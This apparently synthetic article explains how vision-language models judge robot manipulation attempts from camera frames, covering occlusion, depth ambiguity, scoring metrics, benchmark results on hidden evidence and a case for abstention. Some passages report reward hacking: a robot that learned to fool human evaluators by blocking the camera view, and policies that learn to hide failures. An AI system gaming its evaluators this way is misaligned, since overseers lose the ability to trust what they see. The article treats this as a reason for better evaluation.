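# Camera viewpoint, occlusion and depth when vision-language models judge robot manipulation

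## How a vision-language model judges a robot's attempt from camera images

Robot manipulation means grasping, moving and arranging objects, usually with one or two mechanical arms that end in a gripper. Many researchers now train a *policy*, a program that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Trained policies still fail often enough that somebody has to check their attempts. People can watch the recordings, or engineers can write an automatic test for each task, but both approaches take more labour with every task added. Researchers have therefore turned to vision-language models, neural networks that take in images and text and return text or numbers. A model used as a *judge* scores a robot's attempt from images and an instruction. Some judges are general-purpose models given a suitable prompt, while others have been specially trained on robot video. *Robotic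 Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods for scoring robot behaviour with large pretrained models.

Suppose the instruction is "put the cup on the plate". The *success condition*, what must be physically true for the task to count as done, is that the cup rests on the plate and the gripper has let go. The *task state* is what is physically true of the cup, plate and gripper at a given moment, whether or not a camera shows it. The judge works only from camera images of that state.

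### From the recording to the model's input

Robot laboratories mostly record with two kinds of camera. A *third-person camera* is separate from the robot and views the workspace from the front, the side or above. A front view usually shows the arm, cup and plate together, while an overhead view shows where the cup is on the table but gives little indication of its height. A *wrist camera* sits near the gripper and moves with it, so it shows the grasp up close but often misses the rest of the scene.

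Developers choose among these views when they assemble training data. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) included wrist video from one large collection in the training data for their judge, *Robometer*, because the wrist cameras had a wide angle. They excluded wrist video from another collection because its narrow view often missed the object the robot was handling. From a third, they picked views in which "left" and "right" in the instruction matched left and right in the picture.

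A twenty-second attempt filmed at 30 frames per second yields 600 images, but a judge typically receives only a handful. Robometer takes eight. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes a judge that takes ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera, plus the last frame from an overhead or wrist camera if there is one. When Liang, Lin and colleagues tested general-purpose models for their survey, they sent one frame per second, a median of 15 per video. Ten frames spread over twenty seconds are more than two seconds apart, so a cup can slip, bounce and settle without any of the input images showing it happen.

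Resizing discards more detail. Robometer shrank its stored images to 240 pixels on the shorter edge to save disk space. If a frame 320 pixels wide spans one metre of table, each pixel covers about 3 mm, so a 3 mm gap between the cup's base and the plate fills at most one row of pixels. The survey's general-purpose models, however, received images at their original resolution.

A vision encoder then converts the frames into *tokens*, the units that a language model processes. The usual type, a vision transformer, divides each image into a grid of small square patches and converts them into lists of numbers that describe what appears in the patches and their surroundings. In the 320-pixel frame above, a patch 16 pixels wide would cover 5 cm of table, most of the width of a small cup. The language model processes the visual tokens and the word tokens of the instruction as one sequence. Robometer's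 encoder handles each frame independently, so only the language model can compare earlier and later frames. Chen trained only the language part of RoboJev and left the vision encoder unchanged, so the training could change how the model uses its visual tokens but could not recover details that the encoder had lost.

### Three kinds of answer

The simplest judgment is success or failure. In an early example, *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) asked a model a yes-or-no question about whether the robot in a short clip had successfully done its task. They fine-tuned (further trained) Flamingo, a vision-language model from DeepMind, on eight-frame clips labelled by human raters, using a majority vote where raters disagreed. For robot tasks, an attempt counted as successful only if the model classed the first clip as a failure and the last as a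 success. This meant a robot got no credit if, for example, the cup it was supposed to put on a plate was already there at the start. Du and colleagues reported that their detector coped better with changed camera viewpoints and added distractor objects than detectors built for one particular setup.

RoboJev gives the same kind of answer as a probability. The model produces one raw score for the word "false" and another for "true"; call these z₀ and z₁. With small fitted corrections b₀ and b₁ and a scaling constant T, which Chen set at 0.9, the probability of success is

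exp((z₁ + b₁)/T) / [exp((z₀ + b₀)/T) + exp((z₁ + b₁)/T)].

The model writes no explanation. On one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, a verdict took a median of 0.26 seconds.

A *progress score* expresses how far the task has advanced, usually from 0 to 1. The score might be 0.3 when the gripper closes on the cup and 1 when the cup stands free on the plate. For every frame, Robometer assigns probabilities to ten bins covering this range and returns the probability-weighted average of the bin centres, along with a separate success prediction. In training, the label for frame t of a successful demonstration with T frames is t/T. These labels are easy to produce, and reasonable as long as the robot advances steadily, but this method supplies no label for an attempt that goes wrong.

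The judge in *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) gives a single grade from 1 to 5 at the end of the attempt. Lee and colleagues chose this format after a simulation experiment with three tasks. Policies that learned from a judge's progress scores improved almost as fast as policies that learned from the simulator's true outcomes, while those that learned from a judge's success-or-failure verdicts did markedly worse. A five-level scale worked about as well as a continuous one, and people find it easier to apply consistently.

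The third kind of answer is a preference, a judgment of which of two attempts did better. Robometer takes both attempts in one prompt, each cut to eight frames so that the model can't use length to judge quality. Preferences let Liang and colleagues train on unscored failures, because a failed attempt can be ranked below a successful one without a score. They also made artificial pairs, for instance by running part of a successful video backwards and labelling it the worse of the two.

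General-purpose models can produce similar answers from a prompt alone. For the survey, Liang and colleagues queried models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 with two prompts. In the first, they supplied the frames in order and asked for a completion value from 0 to 100 for each. In the second, they supplied two neighbouring moments from the same video and asked whether the later one was closer to the goal or further from it. They instructed the model to pick a direction even when the images were ambiguous, which ruled out *abstention*, or answering that the evidence does not settle the question.

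The survey's classification is finer than this three-way split, with an additional family for estimates such as the seconds left until completion and another for models, such as Robometer, that return several kinds of answer at once.

### What the answers are for

A success-or-failure verdict on each attempt is enough to measure a policy's success rate. Filtering training data requires only a ranking of the attempts. Robometer used its judge to select the 100 segments most relevant to a given task from unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot. For two tasks, Robometer then trained policies on the selected segments, and these policies succeeded on average 4.5 times as often as policies trained on the best rival method's selection.

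Reinforcement learning needs a more reliable judge, because a policy learns to repeat whatever earns a reward, including behaviour that the judge rewards by mistake. In a robot trial by Liang and colleagues, a policy that started at 20% success reached 85% with Robometer's rewards and 55% with RoboReward's. They traced the difference to RoboReward's tendency to give top marks for unrelated actions, such as picking up the wrong object. Liang and colleagues also developed Robometer, and they ran 20 test attempts per result, so the exact margin should be treated with some caution. The same problem would arise with any judge that rewards the wrong actions.

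Judges can also supply the rewards and labels that would otherwise come from human raters. Lee and colleagues used rewards from RoboReward's larger model to train a real robot, which narrowed but did not close the gap with training on human-provided rewards. Chen used general-purpose models to label about 10,000 of RoboJev's training videos and kept only those on which the models agreed with high confidence. This filter removes some errors but not those that all the models share, so RoboJev may have learned shared errors.

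### Errors and how researchers count them

In a *false acceptance*, the model judges a failed attempt to be a success, for example by answering "done" when the gripper still holds the cup just above the plate. In a *false rejection*, it judges a successful attempt to be a failure. How much each error matters depends on what the judgement is used for. In reinforcement learning, a false acceptance teaches the robot the wrong behaviour. When filtering data, a false rejection throws away a good example, which matters little if there are plenty of others.

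A progress score can produce these two errors only after someone sets a threshold. In their survey, Liang and colleagues set it at the median final score of fully completed attempts at the same task. They define "false credit" as the share of failed attempts that reach this threshold, measured on tests chosen to look like success.

Five measures recur in this literature:

- Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. Balanced accuracy averages the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, so a judge gains nothing by always giving the commoner verdict.
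- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
- Macro-F1 is an average over classes, such as "progress rose" and "progress fell", of a score that combines how often the judge is right when it names the class with how many true cases it finds. A rare class weighs as much as a common one.
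- Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score and the true one; a grade of 4 where 5 was correct adds an error of 1.
- Kendall's rank agreement (τa) takes all pairs of attempts, subtracts the pairs in the wrong order from those in the right order, and divides by the total. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one.

The same judge can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. Liang and colleagues trained one version of Robometer only on progress labels and tested it on robot setups absent from its training data. On successful videos, its scores had a 0.93 correlation with time, but its rank agreement across failed, mediocre and successful attempts was only 0.31. Training on preferences as well raised the rank agreement to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64, while the correlation with time barely changed. Scores that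 rise steadily during successful attempts may therefore be little help in telling successes from failures.

Results also depend heavily on where the videos come from. Chen reports that RoboJev achieved a balanced accuracy of 95.2% and an AUROC of 0.993 on 268 attempts by SO-101 arms, a type of robot it had trained on. On 459 attempts from laboratories and robot setups outside its robot-specific training, it achieved 78.2% and 0.890. The model Chen started from scored slightly higher on those attempts, at 79.4% and 0.900, so the extra robot training brought no benefit on unfamiliar setups. RoboJev's AUROC on the unfamiliar setups dropped to 0.776 when it was given only the final frame, so the earlier frames contain useful evidence. Chen worked alone and inspected the test sets during development, so the higher figures are somewhat optimistic as a guide to new footage.

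Chen's accuracy figures for videos from the wider robotics community cover only clear cases. One person labelled 200 of these videos and marked 65, nearly a third, as ambiguous. If a person with the whole video cannot tell whether the task succeeded, a model judging from ten frames has little evidence for its verdict, however confident that verdict is.

A verdict from camera images can be wrong because the images lack the necessary evidence or because the model misreads it. For example, the gripper may hide the cup's base in every frame. A better model would still have to guess, so the remedy is another view. Alternatively, the gap between cup and plate may be plainly visible, but the model may still judge the task complete. Another camera may then change nothing. The survey's benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, distinguishes these cases by labelling the task state separately from what each camera shows.

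## When an image is enough to decide whether a task succeeded

To decide whether a wrong verdict is due to the images or the model, we need a standard for when the images contain enough evidence. A view is *sufficient* if no successful state and failed state would give the judge inputs too alike to tell apart. This includes only states in which the attempt could really have ended, given the task, the robot and whatever else the judge knows. A cup on a plate looks different from a cup on the floor from almost any viewpoint, but it may look the same as a cup held 3 mm above the plate.

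The definition applies to the frames the judge receives, after they have been selected and downsized. Either step can make a view that was sufficient in the original recording insufficient.

Whether an image is enough also depends on which failures are still possible. An overhead view easily distinguishes a cube on a plate from one beside it, but not from one held just above it. Once the gripper has opened and backed away, nothing can be holding the cube up, so the same view may be enough. A view can also be enough to confirm failure but not success. If a front camera shows the cup on the floor, the attempt has failed, even if an image from that camera could never have confirmed a success.

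An image is not enough to judge success if the success condition is vague. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models as judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. It describes a model judging a toy left at the mouth of a drawer. The model's written reasoning considered whether the toy was in the drawer or just at the drawer, but did not reach an answer. A better camera will not help if the instruction doesn't specify how far in the toy must go.

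The survey's benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, uses a coarser version of the same idea, in which Liang and colleagues rated each camera view as giving sufficient, partial or insufficient evidence to judge the task. They took the task state from whichever views show the decisive conditions, so a placement that isn't visible from the wrist camera still counts as a placement. If no view could establish an effect, they left it unresolved and excluded it from the task-state scores.

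### Four sources of wrong verdicts

An image may not be enough because the detail that decides success is hidden or out of frame. *EgoAVFlow* (2026), which describes a robot that moves its own camera, defines a point as visible if it lies within the camera's field of view and no obstacle stands between it and the camera. The system checks for obstacles by tracing straight lines from possible camera positions through a 3D model of the surroundings and the robot's arm. A cup's base is not visible under this definition if a gripper finger is in front of it, and neither is a plate beyond the edge of the picture. Higher resolution would not help in these cases, and neither would knowing exactly where the camera is. Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) make the second point in *AnyviewMeter* about their own judge, which receives the position and direction of every camera. The missing information can only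 come from another view or from an earlier or later frame.

In other cases everything is visible, but success and failure differ mainly in distance from the camera, a problem called *line-of-sight ambiguity*. Tu and colleagues give the example of a gripper approaching its target: one camera shows it moving across the picture, while another looks almost straight along its path. In an early case, described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a robot learned to grasp objects from the feedback of human evaluators who watched it on video. It placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, which fooled the evaluators into thinking it was grasping the object. OpenAI dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

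A third possibility is that the difference is visible in the image but takes up too few pixels. Navasardyan and colleagues note that when a camera covers the whole workspace, only a few dozen pixels may show whether a peg is fully seated or a gripper's jaws have closed. The remedy is to move the camera closer, use a higher-resolution one or shrink the image less.

Finally, the model may misread a view that is sufficient. In one FailBench recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl stays empty in every later frame. Gemma-4-31B-it, an open model from Google, judged the attempt a success, and its reasoning included the claim that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl.

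The same attempt can fall into different categories depending on the input. In another recording, a robot was supposed to put food in a box but never closed its jaws. From one camera, a bunch of grapes appears to be between the jaws, while two other cameras show the grapes still on the table. A judge with only the first view would face line-of-sight ambiguity. The judge in FailBench received all three views, which together were enough to show the failure, but still answered that the robot had succeeded.

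It can be harder to tell whether a judge fails because the image has too few pixels or because it misreads the image. Navasardyan and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash, their best judge on average, four frames and the instruction, and asked it to draw a rectangle around the region that would show whether the task had succeeded. They then cropped the footage from fixed cameras to this rectangle and had the same model judge the attempt. Its mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. The largest gain, about 11 points, came on simulated footage in which a small object sits in a wide workspace.

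Another of their tests suggests that the judge was distracted by the surroundings rather than short of pixels. With Gemma as the judge, cropping raised the mean from 0.768 to 0.787, and keeping the whole frame but blacking out everything outside the rectangle raised it to 0.784. Blacking out the surroundings gives the decisive object no extra pixels, so most of Gemma's gain probably came from removing distractions. In those cases the evidence was already in the original frame and the model misread it. The differences are small, though, and both methods made results worse on some of the sources.

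A simple way to sort individual errors is to show a person the same frames the model received, at the same resolution. If the person can tell whether the task succeeded, the frames showed enough and the model misread them. If not, the frames probably lack the necessary evidence.

### How little distance changes a picture

Line-of-sight ambiguity follows from the way cameras form images. The standard approximation is the pinhole model, which treats the lens as a single point and ignores blur and distortion. Suppose an object is at distance Z in front of the camera, measured along the direction in which the camera points, and X to the side of that direction. Its image then lies

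x = fX/Z

pixels from the centre of the picture, where f is the focal length expressed in pixels. If X and Z both double, x stays the same. A cube at one metre therefore has the same outline as a cube of twice the size at two metres.

A camera whose image is 640 pixels wide and covers a horizontal angle of 60 degrees has a focal length f of 320/tan(30°), or about 554 pixels. A 50 mm cube one metre away, in the middle of the picture, appears 27.7 pixels wide. If the cube moves 10 mm sideways, its image shifts by 554 × 0.01/1, or about 5.5 pixels. If it moves 10 mm directly away from the camera, its image stays in the middle and narrows by only 0.27 pixels, from 27.71 to 27.44.

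The sideways movement therefore has about twenty times the effect. That ratio is roughly the distance to the cube divided by the cube's width, so small, distant objects are the worst case. If the cube is off to one side, moving it away also shifts its image slightly towards the centre. At 200 mm off-centre, the shift is 1.1 pixels, the same as for a 2 mm sideways movement.

Shrinking the image to 256 pixels wide reduces the 5.5 pixels to 2.2 and the 0.27 pixels to 0.11. Tu and colleagues use frames of this width, with eight visual tokens across, so in the example each token would span about 14 cm at the cube's distance.

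Software can detect a change of a quarter of a pixel, because it can locate a sharp edge to a fraction of a pixel by comparing brightness along the edge's whole length. But to convert the narrowing into a distance, it would need the cube's width to better than 1%, because a cube half a millimetre narrower produces the same image as one 10 mm farther away. A judge given only the description "a small red cube" doesn't have that measurement.

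### A hovering object looks like one farther back

Many manipulation tasks end with an object resting on something, and a common near miss is an object still slightly above it. Consider a camera looking down at a table, and follow the line of sight that just touches the bottom edge of a hovering cube. The line continues past the cube until it meets the table. If the cube hovers at height h and the line slopes down at an angle e below the horizontal, the line has to drop by h, and in doing so it travels a horizontal distance of

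h/tan(e).

Lifting a cube off the table moves its image in the same way as putting it down farther from the camera. Lifting it 10 mm has the same effect as putting it down 10 mm farther back if the line of sight slopes down at 45 degrees, or 17 mm farther back if it slopes down at 30 degrees.

The hovering cube looks slightly larger because it is nearer the camera. At 30 degrees, it is 20 mm nearer along the line of sight. If the resting cube is a metre away and 27.7 pixels wide, the hovering one is 28.3 pixels wide, and shrinking the image to 256 pixels across reduces the difference to less than a quarter of a pixel. The cube's apparent displacement would be a warning if the task required it to be at one exact spot, but with an instruction like "put the cube on the table", both positions are plausible.

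People make the same mistake. *J. J. Gibson's "Ground Theory of Space Perception"* describes an experiment in which the psychologist suspended a rectangle above a table on a hidden support and had observers look at it through a peephole. They saw the rectangle resting on the table, at the place where its bottom edge met the table in the image. When they could move their heads or use both eyes, they were astonished to see that it was hanging in the air and was smaller than it had looked. Even observers who knew about the trick tended to see the rectangle on the table again when they returned to the peephole. A single fixed camera has much the same limitation as the peephole.

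### On top or behind

Tu and colleagues observe that a cube resting on another cube and a cube standing behind another may look similar in an image. This case is a good test of the definition because whether the image is enough to decide success depends on the details.

Suppose a red and a green cube are each 50 mm wide, and the camera looks down at 30 degrees. When the task succeeds, the red cube sits squarely on the green one. By the formula above, its outline then lines up with that of a red cube standing on the table with its front 87 mm behind the green cube's front. The red cube on the table is 100 mm farther away along the line of sight, so if the stacked one is a metre from the camera, the stacked cube appears 27.7 pixels wide and the one on the table 25.2. In a smaller frame, 256 pixels wide, the difference shrinks to one pixel. A judge that used only the red cube's outline and position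 could easily confuse the two states.

The rest of the image differs more. A red cube on top covers the green cube's upper face. If the red cube is behind, that face is exposed, and the green cube hides the lower part of the red one. Seen at 30 degrees, the exposed face is a green strip about 14 pixels high, or between five and six pixels after shrinking. An unobstructed view of two differently coloured cubes is therefore enough to tell these two states apart, at least at full size, so a model that gets them wrong has misread the image.

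A lower camera makes the strip thinner, but it also makes a red cube on the table easier to distinguish from a stacked one by its width. At 10 degrees, the strip is less than five pixels high at full size. The red cube on the table would have to be 284 mm farther back to line up with the stacked cube, and at that distance it would look more than a fifth narrower.

The view is no longer enough if something covers the place where the cubes meet. Tu and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated stacking attempt recorded by two cameras, in which the arm blocks one camera's view of the stack. Two cubes of the same colour in flat light could cause a similar problem, because the edge between one cube's upper face and the other's front might not be visible.

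It is much harder to detect a failure in which the gripper is still holding the red cube 3 mm above the green one. At 30 degrees, the held cube appears in the same place in the image as one resting on the green cube about 5 mm farther back, which would count as a success. The green cube's upper face looks nearly the same in both cases, and the red cube's width differs by less than 0.2 pixels even at full size. A view that easily shows whether the red cube is on top of the green one or behind it may therefore not show whether the red cube is resting there or held just above.

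### Shadows, sizes, edges and motion

Pictures contain further cues to depth, and some of them can separate states that position and outline leave ambiguous.

Shadows are useful because they turn height into sideways distance. If a lamp shines from the side at 45 degrees, lifting the cube by 10 mm shifts its shadow by 10 mm across the table. In the example camera's image, the shadow moves by up to 5.5 pixels, while the cube's apparent size changes by about half a pixel. *Distance mis-estimations can be reduced with specific shadow locations* cites earlier experiments in which shadows helped people tell whether an object was higher in their field of view because it was farther away or because it was off the ground.

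The junction between an object and its shadow also helps show whether the object is touching a surface. Cooper, Casati and colleagues (2023), in *The art of the float*, explain that a resting object's shadow meets the object's outline at the point of contact, while a floating object's shadow is either separate from the object or passes behind it. According to *On the Ambient Optic Array*, light reflected between the object and the surface has a similar effect. People see a box as resting if this light joins its base and as hovering if there is a gap. If both the shadow and the reflected light are removed, the box always appears to touch the surface.

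Cooper and colleagues got less uniform results when they showed seven people about 400 computer-generated images each. In every image, a wooden box touched the ground, either lying flat or tilted up on one edge. Without a shadow, people often saw the box as resting on a tiled floor, but they were more likely to say it was floating when the ground had a vague, cloudy texture. A shadow cut the odds of a "floating" answer by a factor of more than 200, and tiles cut them by a factor of about nine. This suggests that without shadows, people's answers depend on the look of the surface as well as on the object. The experiment does not show how well people recognise a real gap, because the box never floated.

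Shadows are also ambiguous, because the distance between an object and its shadow depends on the direction of the light, which a viewer often doesn't know. Cooper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw an object as separated from the surface behind it by about twice the shadow's offset, as if the light always came from roughly 30 degrees to the line of sight. A judge that assumed the same angle would get the height wrong in a laboratory with differently placed lamps. In diffuse light, the shadow may be too faint to use.

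Knowing an object's size helps when the possible states are far apart. In the cube example, the red cube's stacked position and the position behind it are 100 mm apart, which changes the cube's width in the image by 9%. Knowing its approximate size might be enough to detect that difference. Contact edges, the lines where two surfaces meet or one object covers another, can be more informative. The green strip in the example gives the answer without measuring distance, because an exposed upper face means nothing is resting on it.

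Frames recorded after the gripper releases the cube can show whether it was hovering. If the cube stays put when the gripper opens and withdraws, something must be supporting it. If the cube drops 10 mm, it moves nearly five pixels down the image from a camera looking down at 30 degrees. A recording that ends with the gripper still closed around the cube lacks this cue. Moving the camera also helps, as Gibson's observers found when they moved their heads, but that isn't possible with a fixed camera. A second lens or a depth sensor would measure the distance directly.

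### Is the standard too strict?

One could object that no image would ever be sufficient if the judge had to rule out every conceivable failure, such as a cube hanging from a thread too thin to see. People still judge most manipulation videos easily, because they have seen what led up to the final frame and know how objects behave. On this view, a judge should be allowed to use the same information, and lacking a decisive image need not matter much.

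The definition already allows for this by counting only live possibilities. Earlier frames and knowledge of physics shorten the list, often to the point where an ordinary camera is enough. What they cannot do is make two remaining possibilities look different. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this precise:

P(success | images) / P(failure | images) = [P(success) / P(failure)] × [P(images | success) / P(images | failure)].

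If the images are equally likely after a success and after a failure, the last ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of its attempts, and its only failures are cubes held slightly too high, which look the same as successes in the images. A judge that accepts every attempt is right 80% of the time, but only because the robot usually succeeds. Its balanced accuracy is 50%.

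Models may also use prior knowledge badly. Navasardyan and colleagues found that in wrong verdicts, the model often noticed an ambiguity and then resolved it in favour of success. It also tended to judge a task done when the robot had only come close, for instance treating a bolt as inserted once the robot had carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. They informally read a small share of the errors, mostly Gemma's, so these observations don't show how common the habit is.

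The objection is strongest where the prior knowledge is physical, because an unsupported cube falls whichever policy is controlling the robot. Knowledge of how a robot usually behaves is less dependable, since training can change the behaviour. OpenAI's evaluators had little reason to doubt a grasp they seemed to see, since an object that appears to be between a gripper's fingers usually is. But the robot was learning from their approval, which it could earn by only appearing to grasp the object. For reinforcement learning, the possibilities considered therefore have to include failures that the policy has not yet produced but could learn.

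## Verdicts when the decisive part of the scene is hidden

A policy in training can learn to hide its failures from the camera, and in ordinary attempts the robot's arm often blocks the view by accident. A judge that can't see the outcome might lower its score, guess from how such attempts usually end or, if its output format allows, answer that it can't tell. Liang and colleagues designed the Visibility suite of the survey's benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, to find out what current judges do.

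### One attempt, two cameras

The benchmark's 1,117 videos show five types of robot, controlled by trained policies, attempting 52 tasks. Up to three cameras filmed each attempt, and each camera's recording counts as a separate video. Annotators rated the evidence as sufficient in 715 videos, partial in 374 and insufficient in 28, so more than a third of the videos lack some of the evidence needed to judge the task.

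For the main comparison, Liang and colleagues matched 347 of the partial or insufficient views with a sufficient view of the same attempt. The judge scores the two videos in each pair separately. Their correct answers are the same, and only the camera differs. All but six of the 347 views are partial rather than insufficient, so the comparison mostly tests how the judge handles incomplete evidence.

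The benchmark labels the task state second by second. The comparison uses only the seconds in which the state changed and checks whether the judge's score moved in the right direction. It is scored by macro-F1 over two classes, "progress rose" and "progress fell", and an unchanged score counts as a miss.

Of the 26 judges that can work from a single view, 24 did worse on the reduced views, 15 of them by at least 0.04. The table gives ten examples.

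| Judge | Sufficient view | Reduced view | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RynnValue-8B | 0.570 | 0.441 | −0.129 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.466 | 0.337 | −0.129 |
| RynnValue-4B | 0.572 | 0.450 | −0.122 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.389 | 0.294 | −0.095 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.559 | 0.491 | −0.068 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.618 | 0.557 | −0.061 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.582 | 0.527 | −0.055 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.560 | 0.531 | −0.029 |
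| SOLE-R1-8B | 0.494 | 0.498 | +0.004 |
| LRM-8B | 0.158 | 0.215 | +0.057 |

The two RynnValue models, which estimate the seconds left until completion, lost about as much as any general-purpose model. LRM-8B's improvement means little because the model leaves its score unchanged about three quarters of the time and does badly on both kinds of view.

These drops are only a rough measure of how much hidden evidence hurts a judge's performance. Changing the camera can also affect the judge in other ways. A wrist camera, for example, moves and sees objects from unusual angles, which may confuse a judge even when nothing is hidden. The drops would then overstate the effect of hidden evidence. But the rating applies to a whole video, and a partial view may show many of its seconds clearly. Averaging over those seconds would understate the effect of missing the decisive moment. Finally, a judge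 that sensibly holds its score steady while the object is out of sight loses points for doing so.

### A baseline that ignores the images

In these recordings, 90.2% of the changes in task state are rises. A program that always answered "rising" without looking at any image would be right 90.2% of the time. Its precision on rises would be 0.902 and its recall 1, which gives an F1 of

2 × 0.902 × 1 / (0.902 + 1) = 0.948.

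It would never detect a fall, so its F1 on falls would be 0 and its macro-F1 would be 0.474.

That score is higher than half of the 18 specialised single-view judges achieve on the full benchmark. A judge that loses sight of the object can therefore assume probable improvement and still score respectably, so a macro-F1 near 0.47 is almost no indication of whether a judge used the images.

A judge that scores below the baseline isn't necessarily worse than it, either. GPT-5.6 Terra scores below it even with a sufficient view, largely because it often leaves its score unchanged. But the falls it does report are mostly real, while the baseline would never report one, even when a cup is dropped. The score for falls is more informative, and it is low for every single-view judge, at 0.37 or less.

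### The bottle opener in the drawer

In one of the benchmark's recordings, a robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes the drawer. The front camera shows every step. The wrist camera faces the front of the drawer and doesn't show the placement, so its view counts as partial.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored the attempt at 1.00 from the front view and 0.04 from the wrist view. PRIMO-R1, a judge trained to reason about progress in video, scored it at 1.00 from the front and 0.33 from the wrist. One of the Robo-Dopamine models, which score the change between two moments, gave a higher final score from the wrist view than from the front view, even though the wrist view shows less.

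Opus's score of 0.04 is defensible given what the wrist camera showed. Opus was prompted to judge completion from physical states, and no bottle opener goes into a drawer in these images. But the robot did complete the task, so the score is a false rejection. A robot that never touched the bottle opener could also have scored 0.04, so the score alone can't distinguish the two cases. Someone filtering training data by this score would throw away a perfect demonstration, and a policy learning from it would get almost no reward for doing the task correctly.

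The example also shows why whether a view is sufficient depends on the whole set of frames. Once the drawer is closed, no camera outside it can show the bottle opener. The front view is sufficient only because earlier frames show the opener going into the drawer. A judge given only the last frame would have to guess, whichever camera the frame came from.

### Views that show nothing of the task

Of the 28 insufficient views, 22 contain no evidence of the task, and Liang and colleagues tested these separately. The task state changes 194 times in these 22 views, with 182 rises and 12 falls, but none of these changes is visible.

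When asked to compare two neighbouring frames, six of the seven general-purpose models still reported a rise in 55–99% of cases. Jev 1.14, a commercial model that returns probabilities over fixed answers, did so in 96%. The six models' macro-F1 ranged from 0.41 to 0.53, compared with 0.484 for always answering "rising" on these views. The scores above this baseline are weak evidence of ability, because there were only 12 falls and a model that answered "falling" twice and was right once would score 0.555.

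The prompt is part of the cause. It required a direction even for ambiguous frames, and a model forced to choose will be right most often if it answers "closer", because robots usually make progress. But the forced choice can't explain why three specialised judges (Flora-Rewarder, VLAC-Cut and SOLE-R1) also reported rises in 60–66% of cases, since they were free to leave their scores unchanged.

The general-purpose models behaved very differently when they received all the frames in order and scored each for completion from 0 to 100. On the same 22 views, their scores stayed almost flat and rose in at most 7.2% of cases. Flat scores are much closer to what we want from a judge that can't see the task, but the benchmark's direction test counts every flat step as an error. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that views without evidence need separate scoring that counts an unchanged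 score or an abstention as correct.

The second query differs from the first by supplying the rest of the video and allowing ties, and the results don't show which difference matters more. Allowing small changes may also matter, since Jev 1.14, whose scores vary almost continuously, still reported rises in 59% of cases when given the whole sequence. It reported rises in 89% of cases on sufficient views of the same attempts, so it responded only partly to the missing evidence.

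When the task is visible, models miss more falls if they are given the whole sequence than if they compare pairs of frames. Across the full benchmark, GPT-6.1 Sol detected 35.5% of falls when comparing pairs, and 32.6% of the falls it reported were real. With the whole sequence, it detected only 24.4%, but 73.6% of its reports were real. The other six general-purpose models showed the same trade-off. Models seem to be more sensitive to small changes when comparing pairs, including changes that did not happen, and less likely to report that something has gone wrong when given the full sequence.

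A judge's score can stay near zero for a whole video because the robot did nothing or because the camera was pointing the wrong way, so a flat score is not the same as an abstention.

### What more cameras recover

Additional camera views may supply evidence that is missing from one view. Liang and colleagues tested this on 205 clips, each filmed by three synchronised cameras. On pairs of moments, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.635 with each clip's main camera and 0.727 with all three views in one query. Its F1 on falls rose from 0.348 to 0.514. Querying each view separately and taking a majority vote scored 0.048 lower than the combined query. With all three views, GPT-5.6 Terra gained 0.042 over the main camera and Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 0.022.

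Uncovering hidden evidence explains only part of this improvement. Sol gained almost as much, 0.086, on clips in which each of the three views was already sufficient on its own. Additional views apparently also help a model interpret evidence that is visible in a single view.

With whole-sequence queries, the advantage of a joint query disappeared. Sol still gained 0.045 over the main camera, but for all four general-purpose models in this comparison, a vote over separate views beat the joint query. Jev 1.14 scored 0.584 from the main camera, 0.581 from the joint query and 0.593 from the vote. One possible reason is that a typical sequence of 15 moments becomes 45 images, and the model has to keep track of which ones belong together.

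The specialised judges provide a more direct test of recovery. Liang and colleagues gave five of them a reduced view as the primary camera, along with the clip's other cameras. All five did better than they had with a sufficient view alone. Four of the five are Robo-Dopamine models, which have three camera inputs and receive the same image three times when only one view is available, so their gains are partly due to the awkward single-view setup. Flora-Rewarder, which receives the views tiled into one picture, did not improve overall, because it got better when the primary view was insufficient but worse when that view was already sufficient.

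The order of the cameras also mattered. On 18 clips, Liang and colleagues compared swapping the primary camera with running the same input again. For all seven judges tested, the swap changed more of the predicted directions than the rerun did, by 10 to 49 percentage points. Both orders contained the same evidence, so the judges were reading it inconsistently. A single score from a three-camera judge therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of which camera goes first.

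RoboJev accepts final frames from additional cameras, but Chen reports no controlled test with and without them. The closest evidence is two clips, which Chen chose as illustrations, of a robot trying to put a ring on a peg. For the successful attempt, RoboJev gave a success probability of 0.995 with three cameras and 0.988 with the front camera alone. For the failed attempt, it gave 0.022 with three cameras and 0.026 with the front camera alone. The front camera was evidently enough in both cases, so the clips don't show whether additional cameras help when the outcome is hidden from the front camera.

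RoboJev's lower accuracy on unfamiliar robots may also be partly due to missing camera views rather than the change of robot and laboratory. On the SO-101 arms, it received final frames from two additional cameras, but on the unfamiliar setups it had only the main camera.

### The argument for abstention

None of the judges in the benchmark could report that a view was insufficient. Liang and colleagues argue that judges need such an answer, separate from a low score. The argument can be set out in five premises:

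1. Some recordings don't show whether the task succeeded.
2. On those recordings, a verdict reflects only what the judge already expected.
3. A user can't tell such a verdict from a well-founded one unless the judge marks it.
4. The user could do something better with "I can't tell" than with a guess.
5. Judges can recognise these recordings without refusing too many of the others.

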